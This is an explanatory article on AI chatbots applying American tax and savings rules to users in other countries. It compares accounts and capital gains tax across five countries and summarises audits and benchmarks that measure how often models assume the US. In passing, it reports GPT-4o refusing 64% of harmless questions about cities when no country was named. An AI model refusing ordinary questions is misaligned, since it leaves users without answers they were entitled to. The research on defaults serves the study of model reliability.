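# Chatbots that give non-US users American financial and tax advice

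## Why a financial answer depends on the country

People worldwide ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about tax, savings, pensions and investments. These chatbots use large language models, which learn from large collections of text to produce plausible replies. The right answer to a financial question depends largely on national law. Each country sets its own tax on investment profits, decides which savings accounts are tax-free, limits how much savers can contribute and chooses when the tax year ends. Many of these figures change every year. Users often don't mention their country, so the chatbot has to assume one, ask, or answer without knowing it.

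A user's jurisdiction is the country or region whose tax and financial rules apply to them. This is usually the country where they live, but more than one country's rules can apply. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so an American living in London is subject to both US and UK tax rules. The language a user writes in is a poor guide to their jurisdiction, since a student from Shanghai who lives in Toronto may well ask about a Canadian tax return in Mandarin.

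A jurisdiction mismatch is an answer that applies one country's rules to a user governed by another's. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, use a broader term, "institutional-framework misselection risk", which also covers labour law, healthcare and complaints procedures. In their audit, 74.5% of replies to English questions that named no country used a US framework when the models had to give a single answer.

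### Mismatch and three other errors

Suppose a British resident asks how much she can put into her tax-free savings account this year. The right answer is £20,000, the limit for Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs) in the 2026–27 tax year. If the chatbot replies "7,500", it has given her the limit for the IRA, an American retirement account, instead.

A chatbot can also identify the right country but give outdated information, for example by warning British savers of a £12,000 limit on cash ISAs. The government had announced this lower limit, and in the spring of 2026 NS&I, the state-backed savings bank, was telling savers under 65 to expect it from 6 April 2027. *UK Autumn Budget 2026* (Amdor, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Budget of 28 October 2026 reversed the plan and kept the limit at £20,000.

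If a chatbot told a British saver that people over 50 may add an extra £5,000 to an ISA, it would be inventing a rule that doesn't exist in any country. It might instead correctly state that the ISA is the relevant account and that the limit applies to the whole tax year, but give the limit as £22,000, which is the wrong figure for the right country.

These kinds of error overlap a little. The United States lets older savers make extra "catch-up" contributions, so the imaginary ISA bonus could be an American rule misapplied to a British account. An answer can also be both out of date and from the wrong country, as when a Briton is told that her limit is $7,000, which was last year's American figure.

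These errors still need different fixes. More recent information corrects an outdated rule, but not a rule from the wrong country. *IRS raises 401(k) contribution limit by $1,000 for 2027* (Stimson, 2026) reported that the limit for the 401(k), the standard American workplace pension, would rise to $25,500 for 2027. A chatbot with web search could have found this in November 2026, but its answer, though up to date, would not have helped a user in Leeds. Checking the answer against an official source may not help either, if that source is also American.

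### Accounts that look alike

Most rich countries, and many others, encourage saving through tax-advantaged accounts, which are savings or pension accounts with tax relief set by national law. Two designs are common. In one, savers get tax relief on the money they put in and pay income tax when they withdraw it. In the other, savers put in money that has already been taxed and owe no tax on the growth or the withdrawals.

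The American limits below come from *401(k) limit increases to $24,500 for 2026, IRA limit increases to $7,500* (2025), an announcement by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The British limits come from two government guides, *Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs)* and *Tax on your private pension contributions*. The European Union has no common system of savings accounts, so this section uses France as an example.

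| Country and tax year | Account | Limit on contributions | Tax treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1 January to 31 December 2026 | 401(k), a workplace pension | $24,500 from the employee, plus $8,000 from age 50 | Usually relief going in, tax coming out |
| United States | Traditional IRA (individual retirement arrangement) | $7,500 across all IRAs, plus $1,100 from age 50 | Relief going in, subject to income tests for many savers; tax coming out |
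| United States | Roth IRA | The same shared $7,500; it shrinks for single people from an income of $153,000 and reaches zero at $168,000 | No relief going in; no tax on qualifying withdrawals |
| United Kingdom, 6 April 2026 to 5 April 2027 | ISA | £20,000 across all ISAs | No relief going in; no tax on interest, income or gains |
| United Kingdom | SIPP (self-invested personal pension) | £60,000 across all private pensions before a tax charge, less for some savers | Relief going in; tax on most of what comes out |
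| Canada, 1 January to 31 December 2026 | RRSP (registered retirement savings plan) | 18% of the previous year's earned income up to C$33,810, plus unused room | Relief going in, tax coming out |
| Canada | TFSA (tax-free savings account) | C$7,000, plus unused room | No relief going in, no tax coming out |
| Australia, 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2027 | Superannuation | A$32,500 in before-tax contributions, including the employer's | Usually 15% tax going in; usually none coming out from age 60 |
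| India, 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027 | PPF (Public Provident Fund) | ₹150,000 | No tax on the interest or the final payout |
| India | NPS (National Pension System) | No overall cap, but limits on the tax deduction | Relief going in for some savers; part of the payout tax-free |
| India | EPF (Employees' Provident Fund) | Normally 12% of wages, with an employer's contribution on top | Generally no tax coming out after five years' service |
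| France, 1 January to 31 December 2026 | PEA (share savings plan) | €150,000 over the life of the plan | No income tax on gains after five years; social charges still apply |

The Roth IRA, the ISA and the TFSA are the easiest to confuse because all three follow the second design. A British saver who mistook the Roth limit for the ISA limit would stop at £7,500 and leave £12,500 of her allowance unused, which she cannot carry into the next year. If she also applied the Roth's income test, a high income would rule her out, though the ISA has no such test. According to *Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs)*, an adult who lives in the UK qualifies, as do members of the armed forces and certain Crown servants abroad. The Roth is also a retirement account that restricts withdrawals of growth before age 59½, whereas the holder of an ordinary ISA can generally withdraw money at any time.

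The Canadian TFSA works differently. Unused contribution room carries forward from year to year, but withdrawn money is added back to the room only the following January. A Canadian who puts the money back the same year can therefore exceed the limit and owe a tax of 1% a month on the excess.

Deadlines also differ between countries. Americans can usually contribute to an IRA for the previous year until mid-April, but the British tax year ends on 5 April. A Briton who asks a chatbot in March and gets the American deadline may contribute a few days late and lose that year's allowance.

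The pension accounts differ more than their one-line descriptions suggest. A 401(k) is part of an employer's scheme, while an individual opens a SIPP, which makes it closer to a traditional IRA in that respect. The contribution limits also cover different things. The American limit of $24,500 applies to what the employee pays in, while the British limit of £60,000 and the Australian cap also include the employer's contributions. In Australia, the compulsory employer contribution can use up a good part of the cap before the worker chooses to add anything. A British saver who wants to put in more than the annual allowance may be able to use what was left over from the previous three tax years, but an answer based on American rules would instead point to catch-up contributions, which start at age 50.

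India's EPF and the American 401(k) both take contributions from wages, but the EPF rate is normally a fixed percentage, while the American employee chooses how much to contribute. India's PPF resembles a British ISA because its interest is tax-free, but it runs for 15 years and the government sets the interest rate. The French PEA and the British stocks and shares ISA both give tax advantages to people who invest in shares, but the PEA's limit on contributions applies for life rather than each year, and the plan largely restricts savers to European companies and funds.

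### One sale of shares in five countries

An account's name might show a reader which country the advice is for, but a tax rate alone does not. For example, suppose a single woman sells listed shares after owning them for 14 months and makes a profit, or capital gain, of 10,000 in local currency. She has no other gains or losses, held the shares outside any tax-advantaged account, and has a taxable income of 80,000 after allowances and deductions, before counting the gain. For India, the example uses an income of 1.5 million rupees because 80,000 would be unrealistically low.

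In the United States, the gain is "long-term" because 14 months exceeds the one-year threshold in the IRS's *Topic no. 409, Capital gains and losses*. Long-term gains are taxed federally at 0%, 15% or 20%, depending on taxable income. For a single person in 2026, the 0% rate applies up to $49,450 and the 15% rate up to $545,500, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *2026 Inflation Adjustments for Tax Professionals* (2025). The seller therefore pays 15%, or $1,500, before any state tax.

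Her British counterpart first deducts a tax-free allowance of £3,000. Because her income already exceeds the basic-rate band of £37,700, she pays the higher rate of 24% on the remaining £7,000, following the method in the British government's *Capital Gains Tax rates*. Canada taxes half of the gain as ordinary income, so a seller in Ontario with this income pays 20.5% federal tax and 9.15% provincial tax on C$5,000. Australia also taxes half of the gain if the seller has owned the shares for at least 12 months, and the rate at this income is 30% plus the 2% Medicare levy. India charges 12.5% on long-term gains from listed shares, but only on the part of the year's gains above ₹125,000, so a gain of ₹10,000 alone would not be taxed.

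| Country | Calculation | Tax due | Error if she uses the US rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15% of $10,000 | $1,500 | None |
| United Kingdom | 24% of £7,000 | £1,680 | £180 too low |
| Canada (Ontario) | 29.65% of C$5,000 | C$1,482.50 | C$17.50 too high |
| Australia | 32% of A$5,000 | A$1,600 | A$100 too low |
| India | Gain below the exemption | ₹0 | ₹1,500 too high |

The Canadian row is perhaps the most awkward, because the wrong law gives almost exactly the right bill. A user who compared the two numbers would conclude that the chatbot was reliable, but they match only because of her income. An Ontario resident on C$300,000 faces a top combined rate of 53.53%. Applied to half of the gain, that rate produces a bill of about C$2,677, and the American 15% would leave her well over a thousand dollars short.

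For people on lower incomes, the error can be as large as the whole tax bill. In one of the official British examples, a seller with a taxable income of £20,000 and a gain of £12,600 owes £1,728. Under the American thresholds, with pounds in place of dollars, her income and gain together fall within the 0% band, so the American answer would be that she owes nothing. With the same income and a gain of £52,600, she would owe £10,842 in Britain. The American method would charge 15% on the £23,150 above the 0% band, which is about £3,473.

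In India, by contrast, the American rate would overstate the tax. On a gain of ₹1 million, the seller would pay 12.5% on ₹875,000 of it, plus a 4% surcharge on that tax, for a total of ₹113,750. At the American rate, the tax would be ₹150,000.

American guides commonly tell investors to hold a share for more than a year before selling, to get a lower tax rate. This also makes sense in Australia and India, but waiting does not lower the rate for an ordinary investor in Britain or Canada. The British seller has a better option, which an answer based on American rules is unlikely to include. If she sells half of the shares before 6 April and half after it, she can use two annual allowances and save £720, provided the rates and allowance stay the same.

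The Australian figure will change on 1 July 2027. From then, according to the Australian Treasury's *Budget 2026-27 tax system changes*, the tax office will adjust the purchase price for inflation instead of applying the 50% discount, and a minimum rate of 30% will apply to the gain. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, reports that the change is now law. Gains that investors realise before that date keep the discount, as the accountancy firm BDO explains in *Changes to the capital gains tax discount*. Suppose our Australian had bought her shares for A$40,000 after the change and prices had risen by 4% by the time she sold. The inflation adjustment would reduce her A$10,000 gain by A$1,600, and tax at 30% on the rest would be A$2,520, compared with A$1,500 under the discount, leaving out the Medicare levy. A chatbot that correctly recognised she was in Australia could therefore still give her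 the old rule for a sale in 2028.

In *GPT has become financially literate*, Niszczota and Abbas (2023) gave OpenAI's models 21 multiple-choice questions about personal finance, 20 times each. GPT-4 answered about 99% of them correctly and versions of the older GPT-3.5 about 65%. Niszczota and Abbas cautioned that advice that is sound in one country may be unsound in another because taxes differ, and they proposed the user's country of residence as a subject for later research. Their test could not have detected this problem, because the questions covered general principles, each had one correct answer, and none involved a user in a particular country. Some of the questions came from a survey that other researchers had used with American households.

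In the second half of the same study, people estimated the monthly payment needed to reach a savings goal, saw GPT-3.5's estimate and could then revise their own. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it outright), the average was 0.65. Those who rated their own financial knowledge low averaged 0.74, and the others 0.59. The task was arithmetic and involved no national rules, so the result only suggests that the people least able to recognise a foreign tax rule may rely on the chatbot most.

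### Five ways to answer without a country

A question that leaves out the country is underspecified, because the correct answer depends on a fact the user has not given. If someone asks only how much tax she will pay on shares she has owned for 14 months, a chatbot can respond in broadly five ways.

A silent default is an answer that assumes one country without saying so. The chatbot replies that the rate is 15% for most people, and the user has to work out that this is American law. The answer may include a clue, such as a mention of the IRS, but a dollar sign is a poor one because Canadians and Australians use it too. The chatbot does nothing deliberate to protect her from the mistake, and the more fluent the answer, the less reason she has to check which country it applies to.

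When the chatbot states its assumption, it gives the same 15% but first says that the figure is for US federal tax. A reader in Manchester can then tell that the figure doesn't apply to her, but she has to ask again to get the British rule. How well this works depends on where the label appears and how clear it is. "Tax rules vary, so consult a professional" at the end of the answer doesn't count as a stated assumption, because the reader still can't tell which country the figures are for.

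A chatbot can answer by listing the rules for several countries. This protects users whose country is listed, as long as the chatbot gets the rules right. A reader in Ireland learns little from American, British and Canadian rates, though she can at least see from the differences that the country matters. Each added country also makes the answer longer.

A general answer gives principles without national figures. It might say that many countries tax profits on shares, that some exempt an initial amount, and that the length of ownership may affect the tax. Such an answer is unlikely to harm the user, but it is too vague to help much with a tax return. It can also hide a national assumption. For example, "Tax is lower if you hold for more than a year" sounds like a general principle, but it is false for ordinary British and Canadian investors.

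With a clarifying question, the chatbot asks where the user lives for tax purposes, either before answering or along with the answer. Only this approach, of the five, obtains the missing fact and so leads to an answer for the user's own country wherever she lives. It adds a turn to the conversation, and the user has to know which country's rules apply to her, which someone who moved abroad halfway through the year may not. Even once the country is settled, the chatbot can still give an outdated rule or a wrong figure.

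The choice also depends on what the user is about to do. A general answer is fine for someone who wants to understand what a capital gain is, and asking where they live would be a nuisance. For someone about to sell an investment, pay into an account or file a tax return, asking seems the safest of the five options, and prominently stating which country the answer assumes is an acceptable second choice. Wang and Suresh similarly recommend that a chatbot ask for the user's location when the rules depend on it, offer a brief comparison if it has to answer first, and state the scope at the very start if it answers for one country. They concede that constant questions would be tiresome, especially for newcomers who do not yet know the local terms, and they did not test any of these designs on users.

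Their audit also classifies answers differently. It gives one label to all answers that rest on a single country, whether the model names that country or only refers to its agencies and laws. A reply that begins "in the United States" therefore counts the same as one that mentions the IRS without naming the country, so the share of American answers in the audit is an upper limit on the share of answers that assume the US without saying so.

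## Questions that name no country: an audit of seven models

To find out which country chatbots assume, Wang and Suresh of Brown University wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services that named no country. They put each prompt to seven language models in English and Mandarin Chinese, under three system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message). A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers and recorded which country each one was about.

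The prompts cover topics such as minimum wages, hospital funding and air pollution. Wang and Suresh chose the topics using legal datasets and international frameworks such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They then wrote each topic as a short phrase, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures", and removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies.

Four of the models come from American companies: Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.4 (OpenAI), Gemini 3 Flash (Google) and Llama 3.1 8B (Meta). The other three, DeepSeek-Chat and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, are Chinese. The researchers tested the models under three conditions. The first had no added system prompt, the second told the model to be helpful and to answer "directly and concisely", and the third told it to "give only one answer". None of the conditions mentioned a country.

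The annotator, who did not know which model had written each answer, could label it as American, Chinese or about another single country or region. The label "multiple" was for answers that covered several countries without favouring one, and "generic" was for answers that kept to general principles. The last label was for refusals and off-topic replies.

A second person relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 125. Cohen's kappa was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the simpler question of whether an answer was about one country, kappa was slightly lower, at 0.72. Because the labellers sometimes disagreed, differences of a few percentage points in the results mean little.

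### The English prompts

With no added system prompt, the American models answered for the United States in 29.2% of cases and the Chinese models in 16.1%. Together, these are 99 of 420 answers, or about 24%. The table pools all seven models this way, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Language and system prompt | United States | China | Another single country or region | Several countries | General principles |
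|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, none added | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| English, "concisely" | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| English, "only one answer" | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Chinese, none added | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Chinese, "concisely" | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| Chinese, "only one answer" | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

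Without further instructions, the most common reply to an English prompt covered several countries. The Chinese models gave such replies more often than the American ones (61.1% against 35.0%). When asked for a concise answer, the models dropped many of these comparisons but mostly replaced them with general principles, and the share of replies giving American advice hardly changed.

With no added prompt, the American models settled on one country in only 73 of 240 answers, and 95.9% of those 73 were about the United States. Of the Chinese models' 46 single-country answers, 29 were about the United States and 14 about China.

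Asking for only one answer roughly tripled the share of answers about the United States, to 74.5%. The share was higher for the Chinese models (81.1%) than for the American ones (69.6%). A further 21.2% of the American models' answers were about some other single country or region. Several of the prompts concern personal data, where the European Union's law is probably the best known, which may explain some of those answers.

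Wang and Suresh regard this condition as a test of what a model chooses when it has to give one answer. The instruction rules out a comparison, which is often the safer reply, so 74.5% isn't an estimate of how often people get American answers in ordinary use. It may be closer to the rate in an app whose developer has asked for a single definite reply, or when a user writes "just tell me the number", but the audit tested neither.

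The American models also differed from one another. Across the three conditions, Gemini 3 Flash gave an American answer to 53.9% of the English prompts, Llama to 49.4%, Claude Haiku to 43.3% and GPT-5.4 to 25.0%. More than half of these American answers came from the "only one answer" condition, so the rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a user will see. The published rates for the Chinese models count answers about China instead, which were rare in English (6.7% for DeepSeek-Chat, 3.3% for Qwen3.5-9B and none for Qwen3-8B). As a group, the Chinese models gave American answers to about 39% of the English prompts across the three conditions, against 43% for the American models, so a British user would not avoid the American default by switching to a Chinese chatbot.

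### The same prompts in Chinese

The pattern reversed when the questions were in Chinese. With no added prompt, the American models gave answers about China 42.9% of the time and about the United States 0.8% of the time. For the Chinese models, the figures were 61.7% and 1.1%. Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 each answered 180 prompts in Chinese across the three conditions, and neither gave any answers about the United States.

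All seven models were more likely to answer for the United States in English and for China in Chinese, whichever system prompt they had. Wang and Suresh tested how much the size of the difference depended on the particular models and prompts by redrawing both at random 5,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculating the difference each time. For the American models with no added prompt, the American share was 28.3 percentage points higher in English than in Chinese, with a 95% interval from 17.1 to 40.4. The direction of the difference is therefore secure, but its size is uncertain because there were only four American models.

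The instruction to give one answer had a strong effect in English but much less in Chinese. In Chinese, the share of answers about China rose from 51.0% with no added prompt to 53.3% with the instruction, while many of the models kept to general principles. Among the Chinese models, that share fell from 61.7% to 46.1%.

Wang and Suresh say they cannot separate the effect of the prompts' language from that of the translated wording. Some clues to a country seem to have survived their editing. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore, whereas Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. One prompt also contains the mainland's own legal term for asking an authority to reconsider a decision. Two of the English prompts spell "labor" the American way, and "unemployment insurance" sounds more natural in North America than in Britain. Testing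 versions with British spelling or traditional characters would show how much these details matter.

Inferring a user's country from their language has advantages too. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared how well models answer questions about particular cultures in English and in the local language. The four commercial models it covered, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered most of these questions better in the local language. A user in Shanghai who asks about her taxes in Chinese probably benefits from this inference. But a user in Toronto who asks in Chinese gets an answer for the wrong country, and an English speaker in Leeds can't switch to another local language to show that she isn't American.

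### Seven prompts about money

Only seven of the 60 prompts deal with tax, pensions or financial protection. They cover the structure of personal and corporate income tax, value-added or consumption taxes, tax filing, social insurance contributions, financial consumer protection and the public pension system. None is about a personal savings account, a contribution limit or the tax on a sale of shares. So 49 of the 420 English answers in each condition were about these broad financial topics.

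Wang and Suresh don't publish separate rates for those answers. They did leave out each subject area in turn to check whether any one of them explained the overall result. For the American models with no added prompt, the gap between English and Chinese stayed between 26.0 and 30.5 points. So the tax prompts alone did not produce the gap, but the American share of answers to those prompts could still be well above or below the average.

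The form of the prompts also matters. "The structure of the personal income tax system" reads like an encyclopaedia heading, and a survey of several countries is a natural reply. Someone who asks "How much can I pay into my pension this year?" wants a figure that applies to one country, so a model could respond as it does when it is allowed only one answer. But people who ask about money often include a pound sign or the name of an account, which would lower the number of American answers. The 24% could therefore be too low or too high for money questions, and counts based on real users' questions are a better guide.

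The other 76% of answers did not necessarily warn the user. The "generic" group can include answers that describe how tax brackets work without mentioning that the country matters. The annotator had no separate label for clarifying questions, so a reply that asked where the user lives could be labeled "generic" or "multiple", depending on what else it contained. The audit therefore can't show how often a model asked for the country.

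Not all the American answers gave US information without comment. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for questions from people looking for information, treats answers with a caveat differently from those without one, which Wang and Suresh do not. Its rubric penalises an answer that relies on American agencies or dollar amounts when nothing in the question points to the United States, unless the answer prominently says that the information is American or prompts the user to check local rules. Some of the 24% would pass under this rubric. The second exception is generous, though, because a reminder to check local rules doesn't tell the user that the answer assumes the United States.

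The labels also record only which country an answer is about, so an answer labelled American may still be wrong about American law. The researchers sent each prompt with no earlier conversation and no information about the user's location, though a consumer app may supply the location.

### American text, American raters and hidden instructions

Wang and Suresh suggest several causes for the pattern but say they can't tell from their audit which are responsible. The most obvious is the text that models are trained on. They cite Meta's Llama 3, for which only about 8% of the training data was in languages other than English. If most English pages about income tax describe the American system, a model trained to continue English text will tend to describe that system too.

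There is good evidence that English web text leans towards the United States. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) took 100,000 web addresses from each of five training collections and looked up where their servers were. Most were in the United States, and most of the rest were in other English-speaking countries. This is a rough measure, since a British accountant's website may be hosted on an American server. *AboutMe* (2024) used the places named in websites' descriptions of themselves to assign a country to 63.2% of the sites. Most of those sites were American or British, and India, Canada and Australia came next.

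*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages used to train models. A significant part of the text comes from .gov addresses, which belong to American government bodies, including the IRS. Some national domains of other English-speaking countries contribute less. The .gov text is more relevant here because official pages give tax rules in full. But these measurements cover web text in general, and the American share of pages about tax or savings might be quite different.

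It is harder to show that the mix of training text causes the American default. *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (2023) examined the probabilities that ten language models give to different countries, for instance as the next words after "I live in". These probabilities closely followed how often the training text mentioned each country. This correlation is consistent with the text being the cause but does not prove it. A stronger test would train the same model twice, once with fewer American pages, and compare the answers.

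The audit fits this explanation fairly well. The Chinese models also defaulted to the United States in English, and the American models defaulted to China in Chinese, so the language of the text seems to matter more than the company's nationality. But companies in both countries may also fine-tune their models on similar examples, which would produce some of the same pattern.

After a model's initial training, developers fine-tune it on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers. If the raters are mostly American, they may prefer answers that match the rules they know. Wang and Suresh support this idea with surveys in which models' default opinions resembled those of people in the United States and Western Europe. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) similarly found that default answers from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, suited Western and high-income users better, though the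 judge was another model. These findings concern opinions and general relevance, so they are only indirect evidence about how models answer questions on tax law.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British spellings and words, and counted how often each version appeared in data from both stages of training. American versions made up 73% to 87% of the matches in six collections of training text. In 21 public datasets for fine-tuning, 76% of all matches were American, and the share reached 87% in data that records people's preferences about safe answers.

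These counts show that the data is largely in American English, but not who the raters were or whether they rewarded answers based on American law. Spelling also doesn't reliably indicate legal content, since a page in American English can explain Indian tax.

More direct evidence about fine-tuning comes from Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*. They wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when the fiscal year starts and what the retirement age is. They put these to 32 models in 12 languages without naming a country. Their measure of American bias covers the 11 languages other than English:

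*American bias = share of replies that include the American answer − share expected from coincidence*

The subtraction is necessary because countries sometimes share a rule. A model that replies in Indonesian that the legal drinking age is 21 may be giving the American rule, but 21 is also the right answer for Indonesia. On average, the models' replies included the American answer about 50% of the time, while coincidence would account for 26%, so the bias is 0.24.

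This seems to conflict with the Chinese half of the Brown audit, where only about 1% of answers were American with no added prompt, mainly because the two studies count different things. Mor-Lan and colleagues count any reply that offers the American answer, including the 17.5% of replies that also gave the correct local one. In another 8.7%, several answers were valid in places where the language is spoken, and the model chose the one that matched the United States. Only 6.5% of replies gave the American answer instead of the local one, which is the category closest to a jurisdiction mismatch.

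Mor-Lan and colleagues then compared "base" models, which have only had the first stage of training, with fine-tuned versions of the same models. In every model family, the fine-tuned version had a higher American bias and listed more answers to each question. The two increases were closely correlated (0.95). The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model to be helpful by offering several options, and the United States is usually one of them.

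Part of that correlation follows from the measure, because a longer list has more chances to include the American answer. The result is therefore weak evidence that American raters taught the models to prefer American rules, since a tendency to list countries could also produce it. For a user in Spain, a list that includes Spain is much safer than an American answer alone. Larger models also had more American bias than smaller ones both before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

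The bias also varied by subject. It was 0.30 for questions about the state and the country, 0.20 for the calendar group, which includes the fiscal year, and 0.05 for the three questions about law. Some groups had so few questions that 0.05 is not a reliable figure for tax law. The bias measure excludes English, but in that language the models gave American answers more often than an even spread across English-speaking countries would produce, while Australia, New Zealand and South Africa were underrepresented.

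The pattern also appears without hidden instructions from the company that runs the model, which were the remaining possible explanation. In the Brown audit, Wang and Suresh ran Llama and the two Qwen models on their own machines, where no company could add instructions, and found the same pattern. Llama gave American answers to 49.4% of the English prompts and 2.2% of the Chinese ones. Qwen3-8B never answered for China in English but did so for 37.8% of the Chinese prompts. The researchers could use the other four models only through the developers' own services, where a developer can add instructions that outsiders never see. Such instructions might, for example, tell a model to match its answer to the user's language, and they may strengthen or weaken the effect in those four.

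### Local knowledge that models leave unused

A model might also answer for the United States because it knows nothing about the rules elsewhere. In that case, telling it the user's country would not help much. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues tested this with questions about names, cities and customs. Each question had two possible answers, one of them American. They asked each question in the local language, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

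Adding the sentence "I live in Turkey" raised the share of Turkish answers to Turkish questions from 56.0%, little better than chance, to 91.3% in Google's Gemma 2 9B, the model they studied most closely. For French, the share rose from 59.7% to 89.5%. The added sentence contains no facts about Turkish names or cities, so the model must already have had them. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered "green" when the question mentioned Japan.

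The researchers also recorded the numbers that Gemma computes on its way to an answer, with and without the sentence about residence, and calculated the difference. When they added this difference to the model's computations on Turkish questions that named no country, the share of Turkish answers rose from 56.0% to 70.1%. Because they changed the computations directly, the result shows that something like an assumed country inside the model affects which facts it uses.

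Smaller models had a larger gap between the two ways of asking, at 37 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o often avoided choosing, and refused 64% of the questions about cities when no country was given. These models are now old, and questions about likely first names are very different from questions about pension allowances.

*LUCid* (2026), a benchmark for personalised answers, tested newer models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba. At least one of its questions is about money: "which of our banks has the best interests rates?" When the models were told the user's country, 99.7% of their answers to questions of this kind suited it. When they had no information about the user, 9.8% did, and when an earlier conversation only hinted at the country, 82.6% did. In one case the user had mentioned community leaders in Bengaluru, and Gemini then discussed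 Indian banks.

General answers also failed to count as suitable, so the answers outside the 9.8% were not all about the wrong country. Most of the answers did assume the United States or another Western setting, however, and the models tended to do this instead of asking. The benchmark checks only whether an answer suits the country, so a suitable answer could discuss Indian banks and still quote last year's interest rates.

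Naming the country doesn't completely remove the American default. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their test with the country stated, as in "Locale: Mexico". Among the models that got more than 70% of the answers right, the American answer made up a larger share of the more accurate models' mistakes.

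## Real user questions: how often three models assumed the United States

Unlike the prompts in the Brown audit, the 3,077 English questions in *WildSEEK* came from real conversations. Tanise Ceron and colleagues, most of them at Bocconi University in Milan, put them to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and checked the answers for several faults, including one they call US bias. About 9% of answers showed US bias when the models worked without web search, and about 13% did when the models could use it.

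The questions date from 2023 to 2025. Some come from large public collections of chat logs, and others from about 1,000 survey participants who donated their own prompts. The researchers kept questions on sensitive subjects. Of these, 888 are economic or financial, 760 are about health, and 539 are about moral values and religion. Most of the rest are about security, law and politics. The financial questions range from how to calculate VAT in the Philippines to common mistakes in job interviews.

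The researchers assumed that the model knew nothing about the user beyond what the question revealed. But some questions plainly come from the middle of a conversation, such as one about inflation "in this scenario", so the user may have named their country in an earlier message that the test left out.

### What counts as US bias

Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the answers using a three-step rubric. The grader first checks the question for clues to the user's country. A question counts as American if it names the United States or one of its states, an American form or programme such as the W-2 wage statement or Medicare, or an American person or institution. A dollar sign counts only "with US intent", which the grader has to judge. Another currency, or a mention of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), points to a different country. Without any such clue, the grader treats the country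 as unknown.

Next, the grader looks for signs that the answer assumes the United States, such as naming the IRS as the main authority, giving a dollar limit as if it applied everywhere, or presenting American licences, employment law or professional standards as the norm. If the country is unknown and the answer does any of this without a caveat, it fails. The caveat can be either a prominent statement that the information is American or a prompt to check local rules.

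Suppose someone asks, "How much of my savings is protected if my bank fails?" and gives no clue to the country. A chatbot fails if it replies, "The FDIC protects up to $250,000 at each bank", because the FDIC insures deposits at American banks. It passes if it says, "In the United States, the FDIC protects up to $250,000 at each bank. Other countries have their own schemes, so where is your bank?" It also passes if it keeps the first wording and adds, "Check the rules where you live", although a saver in Dublin would still have to work out that the $250,000 was American. The failure rate therefore misses some answers that assume the United States without saying so.

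The failing answer about the FDIC is accurate for American banks but useless to a user in Dublin. It could still get a perfect score on *WildSEEK*'s separate test of factual accuracy, in which software splits an answer into claims and checks them against web pages.

Under the rubric, an answer should follow British rules if the user mentions the NHS, but the definition of a failure covers only questions where the country is unknown. The grader therefore has no clear instruction to fail an American answer to a British question, even though that is the clearest kind of jurisdiction mismatch. The criterion also doesn't cover answers that assume Britain or India without saying so.

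### Results with and without web search

The table gives the share of answers that failed on US bias. "Factual" questions have an answer that a single source can confirm, while "analytical" ones need advice, comparison or judgement. The researchers also tested Llama 3.3 70B, an older Meta model, without search.

| Model | Factual, no search | Factual, with search | Analytical, no search | Analytical, with search |
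|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 9.1% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0% | Not tested | 10.2% | Not tested |

Weighting these figures by the number of questions of each type gives an overall rate for each model. With search, the rate rose from about 4% to 9% for GPT-5.4 and from 10% to 21% for Claude, but fell from 14% to 9% for Gemini. *WildSEEK*'s main text mentions failure rates of up to 32.14% for its four worst criteria, but the highest US-bias rate in the appendix is Claude's 21.0%.

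Ceron and colleagues report a significant improvement with search for Gemini and no significant effect for the other two models. However, their statistical test looked only for improvement, so it could not detect whether search made answers worse. If each model answered all 3,077 questions with and without search, failures rose with search from about 114 to 288 for GPT-5.4 and from about 305 to 640 for Claude. Those increases are much too large to be chance variation between questions, although the grader may have treated answers with search differently.

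The type of question mattered less. Without search, the three main models failed 9.9% of the factual questions and 8.7% of the analytical ones, so people asking for a single figure were no less likely to get an American answer than people asking for advice.

### Why search might make the problem worse

A web search has no information about where the user lives unless the app supplies it. *WildSEEK* doesn't establish why two of the models did worse with search. One possibility is that the search tool itself gives the model a country.

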